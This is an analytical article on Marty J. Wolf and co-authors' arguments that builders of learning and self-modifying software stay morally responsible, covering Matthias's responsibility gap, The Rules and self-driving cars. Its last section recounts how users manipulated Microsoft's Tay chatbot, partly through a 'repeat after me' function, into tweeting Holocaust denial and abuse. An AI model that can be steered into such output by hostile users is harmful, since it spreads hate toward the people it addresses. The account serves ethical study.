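# Marty J. Wolf on the responsibility of those who build learning and autonomous systems

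## 2004 to 2008: does a designer stay responsible for a program that rewrites itself?

Marty J. Wolf is a computer scientist and computer ethicist at Bemidji State University in Minnesota. Since 2008 he has argued, with Frances Grodzinsky of Sacred Heart University in Connecticut and Keith Miller of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that people who build software that learns or rewrites itself stay morally responsible for what it does. The three wrote the main papers jointly and share credit for the position equally. Miller later coordinated a set of five rules for people who make and use computing artifacts, which Wolf signed. In 2017 the three discussed the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*.

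Moral responsibility, in this debate, means being answerable for one's conduct in making or using something. It differs from legal liability, since a court can order a company to pay for damage that nobody thinks was the company's fault. For most machines, moral responsibility is easy to assign. If a ladder breaks because the factory used bad wood, the factory is responsible, but if it slips because someone propped it on ice, that person is. Software that keeps changing after its developers release it fits neither case well. Two papers turned this difficulty into a philosophical problem. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such software does. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that the software itself can be a moral agent, meaning something capable of doing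 good or evil.

### Matthias: responsibility needs control

Matthias started from a condition that most people accept when they blame one another. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose how to act on them. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual lists what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it knows what to expect and accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is at fault. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

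Sometimes nobody is to blame. Matthias imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle drops into a hole. The technician could not have avoided it, and society covers the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. Matthias thought learning machines would make such cases more and more common.

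He sorted these machines into four types. Symbolic systems hold explicit rules that an engineer can read and correct. Neural networks store what they learn as a large matrix of numerical weights, which nobody can interpret directly. Genetic algorithms develop solutions through variation and selection. Autonomous agents, such as a web crawler or a robot vacuum cleaner, act where their maker isn't watching them.

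Matthias's clearest case is a neural network that learns by reinforcement. Such a program tries out actions, measures the results and adjusts its own parameters, even after installation. Matthias described a group of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor office tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, idle elevators should wait there, and afterwards they should stop doing so. A program that keeps adapting therefore serves the building better than a fixed one, but errors are a normal part of learning by trial and error. If an executive on floor 34 waits half an hour for an elevator and misses a meeting, at considerable cost, the manufacturer may be able to prove that the average waiting time will settle at a minimum in the long run. Even with that proof, nobody could have predicted or prevented this particular wait, so on Matthias's principle the manufacturer cannot justly be held responsible.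 Neither can the operator, because no manual listed this behavior.

Matthias called such cases the responsibility gap. In them, the usual ways of assigning responsibility conflict with our sense of justice, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Society could avoid the gap by refusing to use learning machines, but Matthias thought this unrealistic because planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis are too complex for programs with simple, checkable rules.

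How much this proves depends on what the maker is held responsible for. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators of this type if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, but he called that "a different point." His own description of reinforcement learning gives the point some weight. He wrote that the creator of such a system cannot go about eliminating errors and must explicitly permit them so that the system can improve. Someone who permits errors knows that they will happen, though not which ones or when. Matthias's answer was that such knowledge is only statistical, and that the fact that 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance is no guarantee against a mistake. That is a fair answer if the complaint is that the manufacturer made the executive wait, but a poor one if the complaint is that it installed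 a system with no upper limit on waiting times.

### Floridi and Sanders: agency depends on the level of description

Floridi and Sanders, both then at Oxford, asked whether the machine itself could be a moral agent. The traditional approach is to ask whether it has a mind, including mental states and feelings. They wanted an account of moral agency that avoids that question, and they called it "mind-less morality".

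Floridi and Sanders use the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Hilmi Demir quotes a simple example of Floridi's in *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology* (2012), a collection Demir edited. One can describe Mary as a unique person, as a woman, as an animal or as a physical body. Each description takes in fewer features than the one before and covers more things. Which to use depends on what one is trying to find out. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, a research report also from 2004, Floridi and Sanders defended the method in general and tried it on five case studies, including agenthood.

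Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent, at a given level of abstraction, if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if a stimulus changes its state, autonomous if its state can also change without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the "transition rules" by which it passes from one state to the next. They then judge an agent's morality by a threshold on the features observed at that level. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The test is easy to apply to software because the features are often numbers. For a program that sets the dose on a drug pump, the threshold could be the dose at which the drug starts to harm the patient. If the program is an agent, it is evil in this limited sense as soon as one dose exceeds the threshold.

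The account covers animals and organizations as well as programs, because it does not require a moral agent to display free will or mental states. Floridi and Sanders acknowledged that this makes the class of moral agents larger than most people are used to.

Their paper separates an agent's morality from its responsibility, so it does not conclude that anyone should blame the pump. *Behind the Mask* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2012) explains Floridi's distinction. A robot or a corporation can be morally accountable, meaning that a good or evil action can originate with it. Floridi reserves responsibility for humans, and possibly for groups that include at least one human. This leaves open the question Matthias claimed to have settled. If the pump is accountable but not responsible, its designer may be responsible, or no one may be. Neither the three conditions nor the threshold determines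 which.

### The reply of 2008: one agent, two views, three tables

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, took up the part that was still open. Floridi and Sanders had contributed definitions of autonomy, accountability and responsibility, they wrote, but had not explored deeply some questions that the designers of artificial agents need answered. The question they picked was whether an agent that changes its own programming can become so autonomous that the original designer is no longer responsible for its behavior. (In the same journal and the same month, Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, published a separate response to Floridi and Sanders.)

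They used their opponents' method and analyzed one agent at two levels of abstraction, the user's view (LoA1) and the designer's view (LoA2). They then imagined a table controlling what the agent does, and distinguished unmodifiable, modifiable and fully modifiable tables.

Matthias's elevators can illustrate the difference, though the 2008 paper does not use this example. Suppose a table with two rows determines where an idle elevator waits. The elevator waits at the ground floor if fewer than twenty calls came from floor 34 in the past hour, and at floor 34 if twenty or more did.

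When the table is unmodifiable, these two rows never change. A user who sees only the elevator's movements watches it wait at the ground floor for months, then start waiting upstairs in the week of the conference. It seems to the user that the elevator has learned something, but the designer can see that the second row was there from the start.

In a modifiable table, the program can change some of the entries. For example, it might be allowed to replace "floor 34" in both places with whichever floor has called most often that day, but not to change the number of rows or the replacement rule. The designer no longer knows where the elevator will wait next Tuesday, but she can still list all ninety possibilities.

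With a fully modifiable table, the program can add, change or delete any row, including the rule by which it makes changes, which is now a row like the others. Suppose that rule is at first to try one random change each evening and keep it if the average waiting time falls. One evening the program tries a row that delays single calls from floor 34. An executive there waits 1,800 seconds instead of 60, while another 199 passengers each wait 10 seconds less because the elevator skips the long trip up. The executive has lost 1,740 seconds and the others have saved 1,990 in total, so the average over 200 people falls by 1.25 seconds and the program keeps the row, which nobody wrote. A few weeks later the program may have changed the rule as well, and be testing its changes every hour.

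Grodzinsky and colleagues concluded that, seen from LoA2, an agent with an unmodifiable table differs from a human agent. It is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its behavior. Floridi and Sanders's conditions help explain why. The elevator is interactive because calls change its state, and a timer that sends it downstairs at night would make it autonomous. But it is not adaptable, because its transition rules stay the same however it looks from the corridor.

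Full modifiability removes that difference. The three authors supposed, for the sake of argument, that an agent with a fully modifiable table is capable of "learning*" and "intentionality*" (the asterisks are theirs) and meets the conditions Floridi and Sanders set for moral agency. They concluded that even then the designer retains "strong moral responsibility".

The change from "full" to "strong" looks like a small retreat. It allows other people to carry some of the responsibility, or the designer to carry a little less, but she cannot carry none. By 2012 the three had identified one of those other people. *Behind the Mask* discusses automated phone calls that trick people into wiring money, and places the moral responsibility for the damage on the person who chose to deploy the software that way. The modifiable table lies between the other two, so if strong responsibility holds in the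 hardest case, it presumably holds in this easier one.

The disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is also narrower than it appears. They hold that a moral agent need not be responsible for anything, so one could call the self-rewriting elevator a moral agent, as they would, and still find that no responsibility has passed to it from the designer. Matthias poses a harder challenge to the 2008 conclusion, because he agreed that the machine takes on no blame but denied that the blame must then stay with its maker.

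### Whether the tables settle the question

Floridi and Sanders made agency relative to a level of abstraction, so they could accept that the fixed-table elevator is not an agent at LoA2 and still insist that it is one at LoA1. The 2008 argument therefore needs a reason to prefer the designer's view. A decent one is that the question is what the designer has to answer for, and she knows what is in the table. She could not convincingly defend herself by saying that the elevator looked autonomous from the corridor.

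But "the designer's view" covers several levels. An ordinary computer runs changeable programs on a processor whose basic instructions are fixed. In 1936, Alan Turing described the pure case, a universal machine with one unchanging table of rules that can imitate any other computing machine from a description of it. So at a low enough level, the fully modifiable elevator has an unmodifiable table too. If a fixed table at some level were enough for full responsibility, somebody would bear full responsibility for every program ever written, and there would be no second case to discuss. The fixed table must therefore matter for another reason, most likely because it lets the designer know what the machine will do. That reason relies on Matthias's condition of control, which the fully modifiable table fails.

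A later paper, *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, contains a more explicit argument, which its author presented as confirming the claims of 2008. It starts with a mousetrap, which deserves neither praise nor blame because people supplied all the rules it follows. For any other machine, one asks what supplied its rules, then what supplied the rules of that supplier, and so on. If every such chain reaches an outside human after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains are responsible for it. The argument also covers self-modifying programs, because in the examples to date the code that makes the changes stays as the programmer wrote it. It covers machine learning for the same reason, since a fixed program carries out the learning.

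The chain argument supports the 2008 position for modifiable tables, but much less for fully modifiable ones. The paper allows a machine to escape the chain only through a loop, in which a program rewrites the rules of the program that supplies its own rules until the original human rules are no longer recognizable. The author thought such a loop was beyond foreseeable technology but did not claim it was impossible. A table whose rule for making changes can itself be changed comes close to such a loop, yet Grodzinsky and colleagues still held the designer strongly responsible in that case. Their boldest claim therefore goes further than the chain argument can support.

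The chain argument has a gap even where it applies. Showing that a machine bears no responsibility does not show that humans bear all of it, unless there is a fixed amount of responsibility that someone must bear. Matthias's Mars vehicle is a counterexample, because neither the vehicle nor the technician is to blame for its fall into the hole. The argument needs a positive reason to hold the humans responsible, and the paper offers one in answer to an objection. If someone switches on a machine that builds other machines, without being able to predict what it will build, it seems reasonable to hold her responsible for whatever it builds, because she chose to use it.

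That thought is probably also the best support for the 2008 conclusion. People blame a drunk driver for a crash even though he had little control over the car by then, because he had control earlier, when he chose to drink before driving. The elevator's designer also had control earlier. She made average waiting time the goal, set no maximum, and allowed the rule for making changes to be changed itself. If this is right, the loss of control that Matthias described is real but doesn't excuse the designer, because she caused it. Miller and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2012 about robots that pass for human. They granted that such a robot's complexity makes it hard for the developer to understand or control its behavior, and they counted this among the reasons to find the project ethically problematic.

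But the comparison works only if the earlier choice was itself a fault. A driver whose drink someone else has spiked is not to blame for the crash. Which driver a designer resembles depends on what she could have known about the kinds of things her program might come to do, and on whether she tried to find out. Sorting programs by how much of their table they can modify identifies the choices that were hers, such as the starting rule and the absence of a limit, but it does not settle which driver she resembles. The table argument assumes a further moral premise, that these choices leave her strongly responsible for a row she never wrote.

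The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that people sometimes ascribe responsibility looking back, to settle who was at fault for an accident, and sometimes looking ahead, to settle what a person ought to do. The premise is easier to accept in the second sense, since a designer who releases a program that can rewrite itself plainly has more to think about than one who releases a fixed program. Demir reads the three authors this way. In his summary, which dates the article to 2009, they conclude that the designer's ethical responsibilities increase significantly because the relation between the user's view and the designer's view becomes more intricate. Matthias could agree with nearly all of that, given his footnote about warnings.

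The disagreement is over a designer who has done everything one could ask. She has capped the waiting time, tested the elevator for months and warned the building's owner, but the program still develops a harmful behavior that no one had foreseen. Matthias would say that it is unjust to blame her. On the 2008 view she is still strongly responsible, for reasons that go beyond the contents of the table.

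## 2010 to 2012: predictable machines and five rules of shared responsibility

The designer in this example could have avoided the dispute by releasing a program that cannot rewrite itself. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf gave roughly this advice in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* (2011). They argued that people have much less reason to rely on an artificial agent if it can change its own program, as the elevator can. While they were working on the paper, Miller was also coordinating The Rules, a set of five rules that Wolf signed.

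### Why self-modification undermines trust

The three took their account of trust mainly from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. A person who trusts someone hands over part of a task that matters to her. She does so because she expects to gain by it, though she cannot be certain how the other will act. The less she knows about the other, the greater the risk. If things go well, she is more willing to trust next time.

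For artificial agents, Taddeo proposed dividing the agent's successful actions by all the actions it took toward similar goals, and trusting it if the result is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a program that pays household bills has succeeded 990 times out of 1,000, and its owner will trust it as long as the score stays above 95 percent. If the program then rewrites itself and fails every time, its score after ten failures is 990 out of 1,010, still 98 percent. The score drops below 95 percent only after 43 failures in a row, and until then the owner trusts the rewritten program because of the earlier version's record.

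People change too, but usually slowly. Software can change abruptly, and it runs so fast that an agent could rewrite itself several times during one conversation with a human, who may never find out. Someone who runs a fixed program on her own secure computer can keep relying on her experience of it, but when thousands of people use a single copy on a company's server, that copy can change without any of them noticing. Grodzinsky and colleagues asked whether developers should tell users about such changes, and whether there would always be an effective way to do so. They also asked, without offering a test, how much an agent can change before it counts as a different agent, whose earlier record no reasonable person should rely on.

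They acknowledged that an ordinary upgrade causes some of the same trouble. But a developer can test an upgrade before anyone uses it, whereas if a program rewrites itself in use, she can test only the version she releases. Even a program that can only switch thirty settings on or off by itself has 2³⁰ possible versions, slightly over a billion, and testing each for one second would take 34 years. If it can also invent new settings, there is no complete list of versions to test. The three described the testing of self-modifying software as unmanageable, except for programs with safeguards that later changes cannot touch. In the elevator, such a safeguard could be a maximum waiting time stored outside the table. They warned that even protected safeguards might be vulnerable.

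They therefore wanted artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They thought developers should severely limit self-modification after release, and that it might be best to avoid self-modifying agents altogether. Developers' duty to protect the public should limit their use of both self-modifying code and neural nets. Matthias had thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but the three thought the benefits of making agents as adaptable as humans did not justify the risk.

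Their case is stronger against self-modifying code than against neural nets. If the developers freeze a net's weights before release, its record remains good evidence and testers can run the same net as often as they like. The remaining objection is that nobody can read its rules. In the three's example, an agent rejects a bank customer's loan application based on patterns it found in data from a deep recession. If a neural net did the analysis, explaining the decision to her might be impossible. They held that people should not trust a system if they cannot see how it decides. That is a reasonable objection to using a net for loans. It is less convincing as a reason to limit nets in general, and developers have since made them the basis of most AI.

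In the 2011 paper, the three also wrote that an agent that seems to act by itself may hide the role of the developers who launched it, but that this "does not absolve" the developers of responsibility for the consequences, immediate or future. Their best illustration is robots.txt, a text file that website owners use to ask web crawlers, the programs that search engines send out to read pages, to stay away from parts of a site. Nothing forces a crawler to comply, so the owners have to trust programmers they will never meet. Yet researchers found the file on more than 38 percent of the sites they examined in 2007, and when crawlers ignored it, some owners blamed the people who had deployed the crawlers and tried to shame them.

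The 2011 paper helps supply the premise that the 2008 argument lacked. Releasing a program that nobody can test to people who cannot tell when it changes is a plausible counterpart to the drunk driver's decision to drink. A designer can commit that fault without foreseeing any particular harm. But if she follows the advice by capping the waiting time, limiting what the program can change and testing it thoroughly, she avoids the fault, and the argument from trust gives no reason to hold her strongly responsible for any surprise that still occurs.

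### The Rules

Davis, Miller and Wolkenstein recounted the history of the document in *The rules* (2011). In March 2010 the Poynter Center at Indiana University organized a two-day workshop on the ethics of pervasive and autonomous technology, which about forty people attended. The center's director, Kenneth Pimple, suggested principles for understanding this kind of technology. Miller thought that principles for computing artifacts in general had to come first, and began a draft that he jokingly called a manifesto. The document defines a computing artifact as anything that includes an executing computer program, from a phone app to a robot.

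The document grew from two principles in its first version to five rules in version 27. As coordinator, Miller collected suggestions, combined them into new versions and sent these to everyone who had signed. He reported in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (2011) that, by May 2011, fifty academics and IT professionals had helped to write it. In a paper with the same main title, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012) counted more than fifty signers from nine countries, including themselves.

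In plain words, the five rules are these:

1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do so and with people who knowingly use the artifact as part of a sociotechnical system, meaning the artifact together with the people, customs, procedures and other artifacts around it.
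2. Sharing responsibility is not a zero-sum game, and nobody's responsibility shrinks just because more people become involved. Each person answers for the artifact's behavior and for its effects after release, as far as that person could reasonably foresee those effects.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are morally responsible for that use.
4. People can make or use an artifact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to take its sociotechnical systems into account.
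5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or its sociotechnical systems.

The signers left legal liability out of the Rules. This matters in software because, as Grodzinsky and colleagues pointed out, most developers disclaim all warranties, even when customers use the product exactly as intended. A disclaimer may protect a company in court, but it doesn't affect whether the company's engineers are morally responsible. The Rules also have no organization backing them, and users can sign as well as professionals. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that this raises questions about the Rules' authority. Nobody can punish a signer who breaks them, so their influence depends mostly on how convincing the reasons for them are.

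Rule 2 is partly a reply to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. If a hundred people build a program, each can say that her own contribution was tiny. On a zero-sum view she would be right, since each additional person would reduce everyone else's share of the blame. Miller applied the rule to a real case in a chapter of Pimple's *Emerging Pervasive Information and Communication Technologies (PICT)*, a 2014 collection. In 2009 a mother drove her young son into Death Valley, by her account following her GPS device faithfully. Their vehicle fell into a pit on a deserted mining track, with no phone signal, and the boy died before rescuers reached them five days later. Miller thought that the mother was partly responsible because she relied too much on the device, but that this did not lessen the responsibility of the companies that supplied the map data. Park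 rangers lobbied those companies to remove old roads from their maps.

The same idea clears up an ambiguity in the 2008 conclusion. The designer's responsibility can be "strong" however many others are also responsible. But the idea doesn't help the chain argument, which depends on a fixed total of responsibility, because under Rule 2 there is no fixed total. If each of a hundred people has a good excuse, the rule cannot make any of them responsible.

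### Surprises and foreseeable effects

In explaining the rules, the signers also addressed the case at the center of the 2008 paper, stating that the rules still hold when a neural net surprises its designers or an artifact modifies itself beyond recognition. This is the closest link between The Rules and the earlier position. It is also in tension with Rules 1 and 2, which make people responsible for foreseeable effects, because a surprise is by definition something they did not foresee.

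The signers reply in their explanation of "foreseeable". They accept that nobody can predict everything, but they expect makers to try in good faith to predict how people will use and misuse an artifact and what it will do, and to keep monitoring it after release. They don't accept willful ignorance as an excuse. In his chapter in Pimple's collection, Miller described it as the ignorance of someone who could easily have known but didn't ask because she did not want to know. If it were an excuse, a developer could reduce her responsibility by learning as little as possible about her own product, because Rule 2 measures foreseeability by what "that person" could foresee.

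How far this removes the conflict depends on how precisely a person has to foresee an effect. Anyone who tells a program to minimize the average waiting time can predict that it may make a few people wait very long, even though nobody could have predicted that the elevator would one evening add a row delaying single calls from floor 34. If it is enough to foresee the kind of harm, many surprises count as foreseeable, and the designer is responsible for them. Miller seems to have read the rules this way. He applied them to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading pushed the Dow Jones stock index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes. Nobody had planned that sequence of trades, but Miller held that the people who designed and deployed the trading systems were responsible for testing and safeguards against such failures.

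Monitoring widens what counts as foreseeable over time. After one executive has waited half an hour, another such wait is foreseeable, and a map company that has heard from the rangers can hardly claim not to know about old mining roads. Monitoring doesn't help the first victim, and it works less well for a program that keeps rewriting itself, since what its makers learned last month may not apply to the current version. Miller gave a fictional example of a precaution that needs no prediction. An engineer working on radio tags for tracking goods insists that every tag include a way to switch it off, because buyers might misuse the tags in ways that threaten privacy. A developer who cannot list everything that may go wrong can still make sure that someone is able to stop the system.

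That leaves harm of a kind that no reasonable effort would have foreseen. Rule 1 partly addresses this case, because it makes people responsible for the artifact and, separately, for its foreseeable effects. The makers of a program that has changed beyond recognition are therefore still responsible for it and have to investigate, repair or withdraw it, but they need not be at fault for the harm. This reading makes the clause about self-modification consistent with the rest of the document, but weaker than the 2008 conclusion. Matthias could probably accept the clause on this reading, since he denied only that anyone could justly bear responsibility for the harm itself.

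Miller's chapter supports the weaker reading. He wrote that responsibility in Rule 1 is "something short of blameworthiness for all uses", and compared two imaginary utilities. One supplies clean water, and a customer uses some of it to torture his son. Miller thought the manager could surely foresee that someone might do this, but that it would be unfair to blame her. The other delivers napalm in five-gallon jugs to hostile and untrained residents, and its manager is to blame for the deaths that follow. Blame therefore depends on what an artifact is for and who receives it, as well as on what its maker can foresee, and an elevator controller is much more like the water than the napalm.

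In the 2012 paper, Grodzinsky and colleagues were stricter about people who give up control on purpose. In 2010 supporters of WikiLeaks, a website that had published secret US government documents, attacked financial companies that had cut ties with it. They installed software that let the attack's organizers use their computers to flood the companies' websites with messages. When attackers install such programs secretly, as they usually do, the computer's owner is not responsible. These supporters installed it knowingly, so Rule 3 applied to them even though they had handed control to others. The designer of a self-modifying program also chooses to give up control, but unlike the supporters, who knew what the software was for, she may not know what hers will become.

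The 2012 paper suggests what to do about such uncertainty before release. The three agreed that the burden of proof is on developers to show that an artifact is safe, and that if it carries a large risk of serious harm, people should manage its development more carefully or curtail it. A developer who cannot test her program cannot meet that burden. However, the Rules contain no such requirement, and their phrase "reasonable effort" is open to wide interpretation.

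### The same difficulty with self-driving cars

In *Self-Driving Cars*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) applied The Rules to self-driving cars, which can kill people. Although Miller had coordinated The Rules and Joseph Herkert had commented on the first drafts, the three found Rule 1 hard to apply. They were unsure how predictable a self-driving car would be in unexpected circumstances, and they called what a designer could reasonably foresee "an ongoing source of debate". Such a car might contain 100 million lines of code, about ten times as many as a fighter jet, and would share the road with human drivers, cyclists and competing brands of car. They thought that some accidents arising from the interaction of so many parts were probably unavoidable.

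Rule 3 was no easier to apply. A passenger who does not know when or how to take over from the car is not obviously using it "knowingly". In May 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a tractor-trailer turning in front of it, in what the paper describes as the first reported fatal accident with a self-driving car. Tesla suggested that the system may have failed to detect the white trailer against a bright sky, and maintained that its autopilot made driving safer when a driver was watching. Borenstein and colleagues conceded that Tesla's response was arguably consistent with several of the rules, but concluded that more highly automated cars should stay off public roads until companies had tested them more thoroughly.

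That conclusion does not follow from the Rules alone. The three proposed that each company first show, in carefully monitored trials on test tracks, that its system would not make the roads less safe. They wanted the trials to include human drivers and rival brands. Drug companies already must prove that a product is safe before selling it, and the three expected automated cars to affect public safety more than any single drug. The three also wanted engineers to share responsibility for the trials with managers and regulators, even under pressure from their employers.

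A trial of this kind makes the duty of good-faith effort much more definite, because a company either has the results or it doesn't. The trial doesn't require anyone to predict a particular crash, so it leaves Matthias's question open if a company passes and its car later kills someone in a way nobody expected. The results hold only for the software the company tested. If its cars keep learning after they leave the track, the results describe only earlier versions, as with the program that paid the household bills.

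## 2015 to 2017: Microsoft's Tay and the added duties of those who build learning software

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft tested before release and expected to keep learning afterwards. The company launched it on Twitter on March 23, 2016, with the personality of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Two days later, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, explained in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company wanted to see whether a chatbot like XiaoIce, which had some 40 million users in China, would be as popular in a very different culture.

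Within a day, Tay had tweeted that the Holocaust was made up and that Hitler was right, and had insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom online mobs had already harassed. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, by which time it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) put the total at about 93,000 at the end of April, perhaps because Microsoft had deleted some of the worst tweets. Tay briefly came back a week after the launch. Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* that it got stuck in a loop and told its followers several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest.

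Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He attributed the attack to a coordinated group of users and said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack." Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky made this failure of foresight the subject of their 2017 paper.

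### Foreseeing that there will be surprises

Wolf and colleagues define learning software as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. They argue that its developers have an additional burden of care when it deals with the public, because the usual way of finding and fixing mistakes no longer works. Ordinary software does not change its own code after release. If a user reports an error, somebody at the company understands the code well enough to trace the error to its source, and the company can send out a repair. Learning software keeps changing while it runs, usually in a neural network that nobody can read, so its developers may be unable to explain an error, let alone correct it quickly. Wolf and colleagues insist that this does not reflect on the developers' competence.

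They therefore argue that learning software always has the kind of vulnerability that Microsoft described as an oversight. Tay's developers may not have anticipated this particular attack, but they should have expected Tay to do something unforeseen and reduced that risk before release. Adapting the legal proverb that ignorance of the law is no excuse, the three write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", so a developer who releases a program cannot disown what it later does. They had already called such ignorance an ethical lapse in 2008, and they now had Tay as an example.

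The proverb fits less well than it seems to, because nobody can look up what a program will do after a day of learning from strangers the way a citizen can look up the law. The developer could not have foreseen the tweet, but she could have foreseen that some tweets would be unpredictable, and she released the program anyway.

This is an answer to the objection that a surprise is by definition unforeseeable. It also applies to the driver whose drink someone spiked. If he knew somebody at the party was spiking drinks, he should have taken a taxi.

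But a developer who knows only that something will go wrong doesn't know whether to expect a rude joke or a death, so she can't judge how much precaution is enough. If that knowledge made her responsible for everything that followed, the word "foreseeable" in The Rules would exclude nothing, and a careful elevator designer would be as responsible for a surprise as a careless one. It seems better to read the argument as removing one excuse, that she didn't know what her program would do. She can still say in her defense that she recognized this uncertainty and took precautions to match.

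Wolf and colleagues do not cite The Rules, although all three had signed them. The two documents have authors in common, and in both, ignorance is no excuse and several parties share responsibility.

Microsoft could have foreseen this kind of harm in the ordinary way, so Tay is not a hard test of the argument. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study in which people tended to dominate conversational programs and be rude to them, and Twitter's problems with harassment were well known. Microsoft had even prepared answers on some sensitive subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) gives the example of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Whoever wrote that answer had thought about what users might try to make Tay say about race.

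The best evidence in Microsoft's favor is XiaoIce, a similar program that millions of people had talked to without comparable trouble. But XiaoIce ran on less public networks, as Neff and Nagy point out, and in a country where speech is more restricted, so its success was a poor guide to what would happen on Twitter.

### Copied tweets and learned tweets

The case is also weak for the authors' purpose because Tay had a "repeat after me" function, which let users dictate tweets word for word. When The Verge searched through Tay's tweets, it found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. The Verge gave no count, and Microsoft was deleting the worst examples, so the exact share is uncertain.

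A command like this involves no learning and always works the same way, so it resembles a row in the unmodifiable table of 2008, for which the designer is fully responsible. A tester could probably have found the problem in a minute by typing the phrase followed by a slur.

Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive tweets. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." When the reporter for MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) doubted that Tay could summarize an encyclopedia entry, Tay replied with an obscene claim about Taylor Swift.

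It is less clear whether Tay had learned such things from its attackers. A 2019 article in the AI Incident Database reports that it had absorbed some of their language and repeated it unprompted, and cites the Gervais tweet. A case study in PromptRiskDB, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, goes further and says that users skewed Tay's data through the repeat function itself. But Microsoft had also trained Tay on public data before the launch, and a program that strings together associated words could have linked Hitler with atheism from that data alone.

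*A.I. & Trust* (2025), an Ethics Unwrapped case study for students, describes an exchange that is more suggestive of learning. A user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Tay soon tweeted the same claim without the "probably". However, another user could have dictated the tweet.

Tay probably did learn some of its abuse, but it is weaker evidence of a problem in "the very nature of learning software" than Wolf and his co-authors assumed, and stronger evidence of ordinary carelessness. Microsoft's apology does not settle the matter, because Lee never identified the vulnerability.

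### Four imperatives

Wolf and colleagues set out four duties for developers whose software learns directly from the public. They base these duties on Floridi's idea of distributed morality, developed for systems in which many people and programs act together. Most individual actions in such a system are morally neutral or lean only slightly toward good or evil, but their combined effect can be large. For example, ten thousand jokes typed to a chatbot, each doing little harm, may change how it talks to everyone. Floridi therefore judges actions by their effect on the environment and those who live in it. He wants societies to build habits and institutions that combine the actions that lean toward good ("moral aggregators") and isolate those that lean toward evil ("moral fragmenters").

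The first imperative applies this to the software's early training. Developers must control the initial learning environment so that it reinforces good input and isolates bad input. The authors argue that Microsoft should have used volunteers, regulated what they said to Tay, changed one condition at a time and recorded how Tay's responses changed.

The obvious objection is in Lee's statement, where he wrote that nobody can fully predict how people will misuse such a system without learning from mistakes, and that developers often have to do this in public. The objection has some merit, since volunteers who have agreed to behave will not show what a hostile crowd would do. But a company can also pay people to attack a chatbot in private and learn from their attacks without exposing the public to the chatbot's insults.

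The three contrasted Tay with Candid, a social media platform that used learning software to score posts as positive or negative and held back those whose scores passed a cutoff. Candid's software published nothing of its own. Users who knew about the cutoff might moderate themselves, and the three suggested an appeal process through which the developers could correct the software on borderline posts. They thought Candid achieved much the same goal as Tay with far less risk, because a mistake would affect only the person whose post was blocked.

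That comparison is too generous to Candid. Learning to sort sentences is easier than learning to hold a conversation, so Candid partly avoided the risk by not attempting conversation. Sorting mistakes can also harm a whole group at once. The paper's opening example is Google Photos, which, like Candid, only sorted what people gave it, yet in 2015 it labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas. A filter that wrongly blocked one group's slang would do the same kind of damage less visibly.

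Under the second imperative, governments should pass better laws, and something like a university's institutional review board should examine all learning software that deals with the general public. These boards decide whether researchers may experiment on people, and Wolf and his two co-authors thought such a board would probably have rejected Tay because its responses were unpredictable. Their other example was the fatal 2016 crash between a Tesla and a truck. They acknowledged that Tesla's autopilot was not learning software, but pointed out that the truck driver, unlike the man who died, had not chosen to use it. They worried that developers and enthusiasts decide which risks are acceptable for people who never agreed to take part.

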